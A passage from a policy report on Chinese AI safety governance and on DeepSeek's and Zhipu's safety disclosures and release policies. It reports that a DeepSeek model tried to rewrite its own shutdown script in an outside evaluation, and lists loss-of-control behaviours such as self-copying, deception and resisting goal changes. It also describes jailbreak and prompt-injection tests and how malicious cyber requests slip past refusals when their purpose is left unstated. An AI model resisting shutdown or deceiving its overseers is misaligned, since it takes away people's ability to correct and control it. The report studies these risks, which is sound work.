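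- Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- China Center for Information Industry Development
- Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- Peking University
- Shanghai AI Lab
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Tsinghua University

None of them is a commercial model developer.

Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who became the association's public champion, wrote that it was "established with government support". AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state planning agency, later confirmed this in public. The association's exact relationship with the government is still unclear, and DigiChina found no clear indication that it was a government office.

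CnAISDA has no power over companies. When AI Frontiers described it in 2025, it had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website, and it was not set up to run its own evaluations. Britain's institute tests models itself and started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. CnAISDA's English name puts "safety" before "development", while the Chinese name reverses the order.

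The founding document is nevertheless bolder than most official texts. It proposes thresholds that would give early warning of AI capable of causing a catastrophe or threatening human survival. Its aims also include enabling the international community to "curb the proliferation and operation of dangerous models", which is awkward for China because its leading developers publish their weights. Introducing the association to foreign readers, Fu defended open-source models, conceding that they may be easier to misuse but arguing that their transparency helps people find problems. The document also calls on companies, researchers and governments to share more information, but it contains no request for developers to publish test results.

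The association's importance is disputed. Singer and colleagues call its creation a pivotal moment and a significant victory for the experts who had long warned of catastrophic risks. They suggest that the group may already be influencing China's leaders, citing the Politburo session two months after the launch. They also think the government backed it mainly to gain a place in international discussions. The same analysts were less positive in AI Frontiers after the July 2025 conference. They wrote that many observers had expected the Third Plenum's clause to produce a body that tested frontier models, but that China had created "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system".

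The more sceptical assessment seems more accurate. Several of the association's leading figures were advising the government before it was founded (Xue Lan of Tsinghua, for one, advises the State Council, China's cabinet), so the Politburo's language could reflect their advice even if the new organisation had no influence on it. The association's members probably matter more to developers than the association itself. Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT both evaluate models, and CAICT was also involved in the companies' own pledge.

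### The AI Safety Commitments

In December 2024, DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. The Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, led the effort, and CAICT, a think tank under the same ministry, announced it.

Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the companies promised to conduct red-teaming exercises to identify severe threats, and to be transparent with governments and the public about what their models can and cannot do and the associated risks. They also promised to create internal structures responsible for safety, protect data and infrastructure, and take appropriate precautions in open-source projects.

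Some of the Chinese text's wording matches the commitments that Zhipu and fifteen other companies from around the world had signed in Seoul that May, and Singer concludes that those commitments were the direct inspiration. But the Chinese text omits the core of the Seoul commitments, in which companies undertook to define red lines for dangerous capabilities and to say what they would do if a model crossed one. Singer thinks it may lack red lines because the government was anxious not to appear to be overregulating a growing industry.

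This omission limits how much the pledge could change release documents. A company could keep its promise of transparency by frankly discussing a model's risks (level 3 on the disclosure scale), or go further and publish test results (level 4). Nothing in the text gives it a reason to reach level 5, because there is no threshold at which a result would oblige a company to delay or cancel a release. And if the signatories used *anquan* to mean content security, as China Media Project suspects, they might consider red-teaming for forbidden content sufficient.

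Of the four developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu signed. Neither Singer nor AI Frontiers names Moonshot among the signatories, so its position is uncertain.

The alliance's pledge reappeared under CnAISDA at the World AI Conference in July 2025. According to AI Frontiers, the new text put slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, did not endorse this version, for reasons that are unknown. Its absence does not mean that it withdrew from the earlier pledge.

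There is no sign that anyone checks compliance, as neither account describes an auditor, a reporting deadline or a penalty. AI Frontiers also found in 2025 that none of the Chinese signatories to the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

Singer has a better argument for taking the pledge seriously. Working groups of the same alliance produced recommendations and an industry pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the basis for China's binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that remembered this might treat the 2024 text as advance notice of binding rules. The precedent is imperfect because the earlier rules dealt with controlling information, which the authorities already cared strongly about.

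### Growth and open source

In the same months, developers also heard that China's leaders wanted AI to drive economic growth, and this message was often stronger than the one about risk. After DeepSeek's success in January 2025, Premier Li invited its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to comment on the government's draft annual work report, and Liang soon met Xi too. The government also announced an $8.2 billion AI investment fund. Singer and colleagues describe the leadership's immediate priority as using AI to stimulate economic growth, a policy now called "AI Plus".

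Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* reported in 2025 that legislative plans showed no rush to pass an AI law, and that the first national standards on AI security still dealt with current harms. A revised Cybersecurity Law with a clause on AI took effect on 1 January 2026 (未来网, *AI越"聪明"，网络安全越要"在线"*, 2026), but the clause introduced no new legal requirements, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23*.

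China's leaders supported open release. The government's Belt and Road Portal reports that an International Open Source AI Cooperation Initiative also came out of the July 2025 opening ceremony where Li spoke. A year later in Shanghai, Xi made four points, encouraging open source in the first and addressing risk in the second. Schaefer concludes that Xi is not ready to give up open source despite the safety concerns, because cheap Chinese models offer a rare chance to make other countries depend on Chinese technology.

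On 31 July 2026, two weeks after that speech, the NDRC's spokesman Jiang Yi praised DeepSeek and Moonshot for releasing open models with around a trillion parameters, and said that downloads of Chinese models worldwide had passed 10 billion. According to *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly industry bulletin, Jiang also promised to speed up the AI law. The warnings that September, by contrast, named either no company or American ones.

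The two messages are compatible, since a government can want both open models and better precautions. But a company can easily write about risk, which pleases the officials who worry about it, whereas holding back a model would lose it downloads that other officials celebrate. If Chinese developers were responding to Beijing, the most likely result would be more text about frontier risk and few changes to what they released or when.

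### Timeline of signals

In the table, "direction" means officials are expected to act on a statement but companies have no direct duty under it. The last column covers requests or promises to publish safety information about models. "None known" means the rating is based only on summaries or partial accounts of the text.

| Date | Signal | Main audience | Bindingness | Request to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
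| July 2024 | Third Plenum calls for an AI *anquan* supervision system | Chinese officials | Direction | None known |
| 9 Sept 2024 | Framework 1.0 | Chinese developers, providers and users | Voluntary | General only: capabilities, limits, uses and risks |
| Dec 2024 | AI Safety Commitments | Chinese companies | Voluntary, no known checks | Yes: transparency about capabilities, limits and risks |
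| Jan 2025 | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Foreigners | None | None known |
| Feb 2025 | Launch of CnAISDA | Foreigners | None | None; general call to share information |
| March 2025 | Xie Feng on "Pandora's box" | Foreigners | None | None known |
| April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Chinese officials | Direction | None known |
| 26 July 2025 | Li Qiang at the World AI Conference | Mainly foreigners | None | None known |
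| July 2025 | Revised AI Safety Commitments, without DeepSeek | Chinese companies and foreigners | Voluntary, no known checks | Probably as in 2024 |
| 15 Sept 2025 | Framework 2.0 | Mainly Chinese developers and officials | Voluntary | None known for frontier-risk results |
| Jan 2026 | Xi raises loss of control of future technologies | Chinese officials | Direction | None known |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Chinese developers | Official guidance | None known |
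| 8 July 2026 | Xi's "double-edged sword" speech | Chinese scientists | Direction | None known |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi at the World AI Conference | Foreigners and Chinese | Direction | None |
| July 2026 | Approval to draft a standard on agent security | Chinese companies | Mandatory once in force | None known |
| 1 Sept 2026 | CAC warning on "extreme loss of control" | Chinese press and public | None | None |
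| 13 Sept 2026 | Chen Yixin's article on AI risk | Chinese officials and public | Direction | None known |
| 14 Sept 2026 | Framework 3.0 | Chinese developers, users and regulators | Voluntary | None known for frontier-risk results |

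## DeepSeek, from V3 to the systemic risk policy of December 2026

DeepSeek published more about safety when it released its first large language model in January 2024 than when it launched the two models that made it famous a year later. It added a long safety evaluation of R1 in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model, and issued a company-wide policy on severe risks in December 2026.

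### Launch documents before and after the first Framework

The technical report on DeepSeek LLM came out eight months before Framework 1.0. A team of 20 people from different disciplines classified types of unsafe content and wrote 2,400 test questions in five categories. The team judged 2,297 of the chat model's answers (95.7%) safe. The model did worst on trade secrets and intellectual property, with 281 safe answers out of 300. It also scored 97.8 on Do-Not-Answer, a public set of 939 questions that a responsible model should decline, and DeepSeek reported a score of 96.5 for GPT-4.

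Three of the five headings (discrimination, other people's legal rights, and trade secrets and intellectual property) correspond to clauses in Article 4 of China's interim measures on generative AI, which had taken effect the previous August. Those measures are binding, and DeepSeek evidently organised its tests around Chinese rules when it had to follow them. No heading is devoted to a frontier risk. The report is at level 1 on the disclosure scale.

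In the V2 report of May 2024, DeepSeek wrote that 300,000 of its 1.5 million fine-tuning examples concerned safety and that it used a separate model to reward safe answers during reinforcement learning, but it gave no test results. The scale has no level for a developer that describes safety training without reporting scores, so V2 stays at level 0, which is slightly harsh.

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, more than three months after the first Framework and in the same month it signed the AI Safety Commitments. V3's technical report has no section on safety, and the limitations it lists concern the hardware needed to run the model. The closest thing to a safety result is a score of 87.0 on the safety part of RewardBench, which tests how well a model judges other models' answers and so shows little about how V3 itself behaves. AI Agent Index's *DeepSeek-V3*, an entry in a catalogue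 hosted at MIT, lists the developer's safety policies as "Unknown". V3 is at level 0.

The R1 preprint of January 2025 is also at level 0. DeepSeek described a final round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness but published no safety scores. The only measurable side effect of this training was a lower score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, where R1 got 63.7% and the older V3 got 68.0%. DeepSeek said that R1 had begun refusing some questions and would have exceeded 70% without the safety training. Refusals on a test of facts suggest that the training served content security at least in part, although DeepSeek did not describe the questions R1 refused.

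Any quick effect of Framework 1.0 or the December pledge should have appeared in the documents for V3 or R1, but both disclosed less than DeepSeek had in January 2024. Although DeepSeek could not have built a programme of dangerous-capability evaluations in a few months, it had time to write a paragraph about loss of control.

### How safety testing entered the Nature paper

*Nature* published a revised and much longer account of R1 on 17 September 2025, two days after TC260 released Framework 2.0. The paper is very unlikely to have been a response to Framework 2.0, because *Nature* received the manuscript on 14 February 2025 and accepted it on 17 July, two months before the Framework came out.

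DeepSeek added the safety material between those dates because referees had pointed out that the manuscript lacked information about safety tests. For example, it had no estimate of how easily someone could build an unsafe model from R1. The new section covered how DeepSeek had evaluated R1's safety and how the model compared with its rivals. *Bring us your LLMs* (2025), a *Nature* editorial that accompanied the paper, describes the exchange.

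The referees' request is enough to explain why DeepSeek complied, since authors who want *Nature* to accept their paper generally do what referees ask. Beijing's earlier signals, including Framework 1.0 and the Politburo's study session of April 2025, may also have made DeepSeek more willing to comply.

The added tests included six standard benchmarks and an in-house test of 1,120 questions across 28 subcategories in four domains, according to *Chapter 10 of DeepSeek-R1*, an online summary of the safety material. DeepSeek also tested R1 in many languages and against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. Jailbreaks sharply increased harmful answers from every model in the comparison.

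DeepSeek rated R1's own safety as moderate, comparable to the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. It claimed a much better result when R1 ran with the company's "risk control system", which filters conversations by keyword and has a model review them. That system runs on DeepSeek's servers, so anyone who downloads R1 gets only the moderate level of safety. They can lower it further by retraining the model.

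R1's clearest weakness was intellectual property. For example, it wrote out song lyrics when it should have declined. This lowered its score on HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks, which mixes copyright questions with requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. A reader who saw only the total HarmBench score could easily mistake the copyright failures for failures on weapons requests.

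DeepSeek went somewhat further in the paper's ethics statement. It acknowledged that a jailbroken R1 could produce plans for making explosives, that better reasoning would make such plans more workable, and that fine-tuning could undo the model's protections. This is close to level 3, but that level requires harms more severe than those from explosives. The paper is at level 2 because the tests included some severe misuse prompts. It counts as later text, so R1's launch rating remains 0.

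### The tests DeepSeek kept private

In the same month, a press report suggested that DeepSeek had done more testing than it had published. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* relays a South China Morning Post story, which cited unnamed sources, that DeepSeek had quietly completed a frontier-risk evaluation of its models. The evaluation's scope and timing are unknown, and reporters could not get a comment from the company.

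The evidence is thin. It comes from anonymous sources in a single newspaper, and the risks mentioned are to "public safety and social stability". In China, "social stability" could easily cover political content. The story is still plausible because DeepSeek had said publicly that it tested its models. An undated DeepSeek page on its training methods mentions safety assessments, red-team testing and an internal risk management system, but gives no results. The page lists privacy, copyright, data security, content safety, bias and discrimination as misuse risks, but no frontier risks.

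If the newspaper's sources were right, DeepSeek's level 0 documents do not mean that it ran no tests, and a later increase in disclosure would be ambiguous too. DeepSeek might have started testing for frontier risks, or it might have started publishing tests it was already running. Publishing existing tests would still be worth knowing about, but it would affect safety much less.

The account also suggests why official concern might reduce disclosure. Sarah Sun, who directs the Singapore non-profit AI Governance Exchange, told reporters that American companies publish risk assessments partly because it helps them raise money. Chang and Hsiao explain that Chinese companies tend to avoid the subject because a model with a reputation for danger causes trouble with regulators and investors. A Chinese developer might therefore respond to a worried regulator by testing more and publishing less.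 Its published safety documentation would then stay the same or even shrink, although official concern had led it to test more.

### V3.2, V4 and a commissioned evaluation

V3.2 was DeepSeek's first major release after both Framework 2.0 and the *Nature* paper. The company already had safety tests it could have run on the new model, but it launched V3.2 in December 2025 without a comparable section on safety testing, which puts the model at level 0. Transformer reports that DeepSeek described V3.2 as only slightly behind the best American models, so the company could not plausibly have thought it too weak to need testing.

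The return to level 0 supports the view that referees were responsible for the safety section in *Nature*. DeepSeek stopped reporting such results when there was no referee to ask for them, whereas a company that had changed its disclosure policy, whether because of Beijing or its own convictions, would probably have continued.

Dong reports in *Quality Check Report on DeepSeek's Output* that DeepSeek's transparency page dates V4 to 24 April 2026. The exact levels of V4 and its successor, V4.1, are uncertain, but level 4 is unlikely because the Chinese and English press accounts of the December policy mention no earlier frontier-risk results that DeepSeek itself had published for either model.

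DeepSeek did, however, pay for an outside evaluation of V4. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), published in late November, covers an updated version, apparently dated 13 August, judging by its name. Concordia AI ran the whole evaluation, from designing the tests to interpreting the results. Concordia AI says that DeepSeek did not vet, change or block the conclusions, and that the two agreed the fee beforehand, regardless of the outcome. These conditions make the findings more credible, though some conflict of interest may remain because an evaluator may hope for more work from the same client.

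Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) reports that the model was safer than its predecessor, but that its protections were fragile and left a risk of misuse, particularly for cyberattacks. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026) reports that, in a shutdown test, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with them. If these figures are right, people who run the downloaded weights without those guardrails face the higher rate.

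The results on dangerous capabilities were more reassuring. Concordia AI placed the model below the leading open and closed models in all five areas it tested, according to Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig kontroll* (2026), an AI-written article on a Swedish news site.

Concordia AI's report is the best evidence that DeepSeek's attitude changed, although it does not raise the level of the company's own documents. DeepSeek reportedly kept its frontier-risk results private in 2025, but in 2026 it paid for an outside evaluation and did not veto the unflattering conclusions.

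| Document | Date | Safety content | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek LLM report | January 2024 | 2,400 in-house questions, 95.7% of answers safe; 97.8 on Do-Not-Answer | 1 |
| V2 report | May 2024 | Safety training described, no scores | 0 |
| V3 report | December 2024 | No test of the model's own safety | 0 |
| R1 preprint | January 2025 | Harmlessness training mentioned, no scores | 0 |
| R1 paper in *Nature* | September 2025 | Six benchmarks, 1,120 in-house questions, jailbreak tests | 2 (later text) |
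| V3.2 report | December 2025 | No safety tests reported | 0 |
| V4 documents | April 2026 | No frontier-risk results from DeepSeek known | Uncertain, probably below 4 |
| V4.1 documents | 2026 | No frontier-risk results from DeepSeek known | Uncertain, probably below 4 |

### How the December 2026 policy works

On 3 December 2026, about a week after Concordia AI's report, DeepSeek posted a 12-page summary of its systemic risk policy. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) is the fullest press account.

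DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably guide, modify or shut down a model. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, the company includes behaviour such as a model copying or improving itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals, seeking power, or building other AI systems on its own. None of DeepSeek's earlier technical reports is this specific about loss of control.

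In each of the four areas, DeepSeek's evaluators must determine, in order, what the model is capable of, whether it is inclined to use that capability, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. The second step is included because, as Yicai explains, DeepSeek distinguishes a model that could deceive people from one that tends to. Concordia AI's shutdown test, for example, tests inclination by checking whether models edit a shutdown script, which many of them could do.

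The safeguards DeepSeek can apply depend on how it distributes the model. The company can filter requests and answers on its website and through its API, the paid interface for software developers, but not when someone runs downloaded weights. DeepSeek therefore requires separate approvals for hosted service and open release. Before DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, evaluators must test the model again with the service-side filters switched off. 程 mentions this test only as a condition for the middle tier, but 赵 and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) report that it applies to every model that DeepSeek plans to release openly.

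DeepSeek then assigns the model a tier in each risk area by comparing it with the strongest models that anyone can download and with the world's leading models that are available only through a controlled interface. It doesn't consider the model's overall ranking, because a mediocre model might still be unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing weights |
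|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open model, below the frontier group | Red-line analysis, strict safeguards, testing without service-side filters, consideration of staged release, committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier group | Red-line analysis showing a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

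In a red-line analysis, evaluators compare the risk that remains after safeguards with a red line, a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. In a separate step that DeepSeek calls risk estimation, they record each harm's severity and likelihood, the uncertainty and its sources, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The marginal contribution is what this model would add to the danger from models already available. At L2, DeepSeek also prioritizes safeguards that still work after release, such as changes to the model itself.

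The AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee oversees the policy, and DeepSeek needs its approval to release weights at L2 or above. The committee's members, of whom there must be at least seven, including a chair and two vice-chairs, come from the management, safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. Yicai Global reports that it may invite outside experts. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek requires the teams that evaluate models to be organisationally independent of the teams that release them. However, the committee that makes the final decision includes managers and product staff, who have commercial reasons to want a release.

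DeepSeek's most important documentation commitment is to publish a model card with every release of a general-purpose model. In the card, or in the technical report where there is one, DeepSeek will state that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk areas covered, summarise the results, including those from outside evaluators, and give reasons for the release decision. A summary with actual results for a frontier risk would reach level 4. If DeepSeek also explained how those results led to the decision, the card would reach level 5, which no earlier DeepSeek document is known to have done.

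### One hypothetical model

Suppose DeepSeek scores a new model's dangerous capability in each area from 0 to 100. The numbers here are invented, and a real assessment would combine several tests with expert judgement.

| Risk area | New model | Strongest open model | Frontier level | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 55 | 80 | L2 |
| Chemical and biological | 40 | 48 | 70 | L1 |
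| Harmful manipulation | 72 | 66 | 70 | L3 |
| Loss of control | 30 | 35 | 60 | L1 |

DeepSeek might approve the hosted service first, after finding that its filters catch most attempts at large-scale manipulation. The filters don't protect the open weights, so evaluators test the model again without them. The manipulation score of 72 is above the frontier level, and the company cannot publish the weights unless it documents a safety margin below the red line.

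If DeepSeek finds no such margin, its options include pausing the release, switching to another version and removing the dangerous capability, according to the news site 凤凰网科技. Suppose the company retrains the model and brings the manipulation score down to 68, which is L2. It then needs to complete the red-line analysis for both cyberattacks and manipulation, apply strict safeguards, consider a staged release and get the committee's approval. If it succeeds, it publishes the weights with a card summarizing these findings.

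If the company had waited, and a competitor had meanwhile published an open model that scored 65 for cyberattacks, DeepSeek's model, still at 62, would have dropped from L2 to L1 in that area without becoming any safer. There is a reasonable argument for this, since one more model gives criminals little extra help if they can already download a better one. But if every developer reasons this way, the least cautious one sets the standard for all of them. DeepSeek requires a record of each release's cumulative contribution, which might reveal the problem, but a model at L1 needs neither a red-line analysis nor the committee's approval.

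The comparison also suggests that the policy would have changed little for DeepSeek's recent flagship, V4 Pro. If the model was below the leading open models in all of Concordia AI's test areas, as Techkoll reports, it would probably have qualified for L1 throughout. Its behaviour in the shutdown test might still have counted against it in the ordinary safety assessment, but would not by itself have moved it to a higher tier, because the tiers are based on capability.

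### What the policy leaves open

DeepSeek sets no fixed numerical limits. ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgement and has not committed to publishing its full safety-margin analysis for top-tier models. Outsiders would therefore learn that DeepSeek had judged the margin sufficient, but they could not check its size. The argument for relying on judgement is that tests for these risks are immature, and a precise threshold on a poor test can give false confidence. But DeepSeek could publish its reasoning without setting a threshold.

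Another gap is that switching off the service-side filters shows only how the downloaded model behaves as released, not what it could do after someone trained away its refusals. DeepSeek acknowledged this danger in the *Nature* paper, but no press account of the policy mentions a test for it. In the hypothetical case, if retraining only taught the model to refuse to write propaganda, the model might score 68 while keeping all the skill that had earned it a 72.

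The licence is a weak safeguard too. DeepSeek promises that its licences and acceptable-use terms will cover the harms named in the policy, but ChinaTechNews reports that the company still releases its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which doesn't restrict how people use them. DeepSeek would need to add terms to keep its promise, and these would be hard to enforce against anyone who had downloaded the weights anonymously.

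DeepSeek now promises less on technical reports than it did before. On its undated page about training methods, it said it published a comprehensive technical report for each model. Under the new policy, it will do so only where appropriate, although every general-purpose release will have a card. A card can summarize safety results well, but it has less room for the methods, which readers need to judge a score.

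DeepSeek published the policy on 3 December 2026. As of 6 December, no model was known to have been released under it, so it has not raised any model's disclosure level. The first model card issued under the policy will show whether the promised statement contains real results or one sentence saying that DeepSeek has completed an evaluation.

### Where the red lines came from

ChinaTechNews traces the policy's red-line categories to the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, which Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published jointly. This is a separate document from TC260's Framework 2.0, despite the similar name.

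In its evaluation report of July 2025, the laboratory had defined a red line as an intolerable level of risk and a "yellow line" as an early warning. The two lines create three zones. Developers can deploy models in the green zone routinely, must strengthen safeguards and control deployment in the yellow zone, and should suspend development or deployment in the red zone. The consequences of DeepSeek's three tiers escalate in a similar way, but the company assigns tiers by comparing a model with other models, while the laboratory assigns zones using thresholds for the risk itself. DeepSeek applies such a threshold only when a model reaches L2.

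The Shanghai AI Laboratory is a founding member of CnAISDA, so state-supported work could plausibly have influenced DeepSeek's policy. Concordia AI is not a founding member, but it helped write the red lines and then evaluated V4 Pro for DeepSeek. DeepSeek's ideas about frontier risk thus seem to come most directly from a small group of Chinese specialists, some of them in state-backed institutions.

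TC260's influence is harder to find. DeepSeek uses three tiers, while version 2.0 of the Framework has five grades, and DeepSeek uses at most one of the Framework's grading factors, the system's level of intelligence. DeepSeek also omits nuclear weapons and missiles, which TC260 groups with chemical and biological weapons. Its narrower category matches the "biological and chemical risks" in the Shanghai laboratory's evaluations. "Systemic risk" is the European Commission's (2025) term for risks from the most advanced models.

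The ethics committee has a more obvious official source. China's trial measures on science and technology ethics review, in force since December 2023, require such a committee to have a chair and at least seven members. DeepSeek's committee has a similar name and the same seven-member minimum. The measures also call for members from outside the organisation, whereas DeepSeek invites outside experts only when necessary, according to Yicai Global. The resemblance is good evidence that DeepSeek had domestic compliance in mind, but the measures predate all of Beijing's recent signals on frontier risk.

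DeepSeek also helped draft a Chinese safety standard for generative AI, though it is not among the known contributors to TC260's Framework. A translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists DeepSeek's Beijing subsidiary among the drafters, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Baidu. DeepSeek's staff could have learned about the authorities' concerns through that work, long before Xi or the CAC expressed them in public.

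The timing is consistent with the 2026 signals having had an effect. DeepSeek published its policy 80 days after Framework 3.0, and less than five months after Xi spoke about loss of control in Shanghai. But the company gave a different reason. According to IT之家, the policy opens by citing rapid gains in capability and growing research evidence that frontier models may already be able to cause systemic harm. If DeepSeek had wanted credit with the regulator, it would have had good reason to mention the Framework there, but none of the press accounts reports that it did.

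## Zhipu's GLM models and the delayed release of GLM-5.3

In May 2024, four months before TC260 issued the first Framework, Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI summit in Seoul. It was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories. Under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks.

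According to the law firm Freshfields, each company had to set out in its framework the thresholds above which it considered a risk intolerable and how it would stay below them. If its safeguards could not keep a model's risk under the threshold, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to release the details before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

Zhipu missed that deadline. AI Frontiers found later in 2025 that no Chinese signatory had kept the Seoul promises, and Zhipu is not known to have published a framework since. Most of the other signatories did publish one. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, includes at least ten of the original sixteen. Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada are on the list, so companies smaller than Google were able to produce a framework.

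Zhipu had thus promised foreign governments more than TC260 ever asked of it. A company that published its thresholds and applied them to each model would come close to level 5 on the disclosure scale. But the promise had no visible effect on Zhipu's documents for two years, which is a reason to expect little from Beijing's vaguer requests.

### Content tests in the GLM-4 and GLM-4.5 reports

Zhipu published its report on the ChatGLM family, up to GLM-4, in June 2024. The safety results in it come from SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers at Tsinghua University wrote in seven categories:

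- ethics and morality
- illegal activities
- mental health
- offensiveness
- physical health
- privacy and property
- unfairness and bias

GLM-4 averaged about 87%, about the same as Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and slightly behind OpenAI's GPT-4 models. Its scores ranged from 66% on unfairness and bias to about 93% on mental health. Zhipu also described a red team that looked for questions likely to provoke unsafe answers, but did not report any tests of severe misuse. The report is at level 1.

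The GLM-4.5 report came out in mid-2025, after the first Framework and after Zhipu had signed the Chinese companies' December 2024 safety pledge. Zhipu again used SafetyBench, and the average score rose to about 90%. Physical health was the best category, at about 97%, and unfairness and bias was still the worst, at about 77%. This report is also at level 1, so neither the Framework nor the pledge changed what Zhipu measured.

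None of the seven categories covers biological weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. The multiple-choice format is also a limitation, because a model that can identify the answer people approve of may still act differently when a user gives it a task and a set of tools. A model with a perfect score could also have considerable skill at breaking into computers.

### GLM-5 and the results missing from GLM-5.2

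By February 2026 Zhipu was selling its models mainly as coding tools. The abstract of *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the model released that month, is mostly about coding. It mentions "model alignment" only as one aim of a more efficient reinforcement learning system.

Zhipu's model card for *GLM-5* includes a score on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test with 1,507 tasks in which a model must locate a known flaw in a program's source code and prove it by triggering an error. Zhipu listed the test as a measure of quality, alongside tests of customer service and of running a simulated vending business. In this report's ratings, a cyber score counts towards level 4 only if the developer presents it as relevant to risk, so GLM-5's level is uncertain but probably no higher than 1. Without that rule, the score could arguably count as the result of a dangerous-capability evaluation and put the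 card at level 4, because finding flaws is an early step in many cyberattacks.

Zhipu released GLM-5.2 with open weights on 16 June 2026. Three weeks later the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which evaluates AI models for the US government, published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). According to the assessment, Zhipu had published no benchmark results on the model's cyber capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards against misuse. The documentation for GLM-5.2 is therefore at level 0, below the report on GLM-4 two years earlier.

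CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest cyber capabilities of any open-weight model at its release, about equal to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. In ExploitBench, one of CAISI's tests, a model tries to build working attacks from 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

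CAISI tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 requests for help with hacking, all with an openly malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused when given ten ExploitBench tasks, which require much the same skills but state no malicious purpose. A refusal rate can therefore reveal little, since an attacker who leaves out the motive would apparently not be refused. On sensitive biological questions, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models CAISI tested but much more often than the American ones.

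Some of the missing results would have made Zhipu look good. CAISI tried to hijack the model by planting hostile instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents that the model read while working as an agent. None of the 31 public attacks ever succeeded. A company hiding bad news would still have had reason to publish this good result, so it seems more likely that Zhipu either had not run such tests or did not think its customers cared about them.

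CAISI belongs to a government that competes with China in AI, and a CAC official would soon accuse unnamed countries of faking test reports on models. But Zhipu's own figures support CAISI on the one result that readers can check. In August, as a baseline for its next model, Zhipu published an ExploitBench score of 24.4% for GLM-5.2, slightly higher than CAISI's. Zhipu counted everything the model achieved over three attempts, which may explain the difference.

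### Why Zhipu held back the weights of GLM-5.3

Zhipu launched GLM-5.3 on Friday 14 August 2026 and announced that it would wait two weeks before publishing the weights. In the launch post, quoted in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu said the model was its most capable so far at finding vulnerabilities, analysing how to exploit them and completing complex security tasks. It said these skills could help defenders but also created "clear dual-use risks", and that it was "therefore taking a staged approach to release". Selected security partners would evaluate the model in controlled settings, broader access would follow, and the weights would come last, after the safety evaluations.

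In the model card for *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu wrote that cyber capability had "developed faster than we expected" during training. The passage's heading calls the capability "emergent", which is only partly right, because Zhipu had trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that the company wanted a model that could find flaws, but the model's ability to exploit them unexpectedly grew even more. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so the whole gain came from about two months of additional training.

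The table gives the scores Zhipu published for its two models and for two leading American ones, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (building attacks on V8) | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, 2-hour limit (attacks completed, out of 869) | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
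| ExploitGym, 6-hour limit | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

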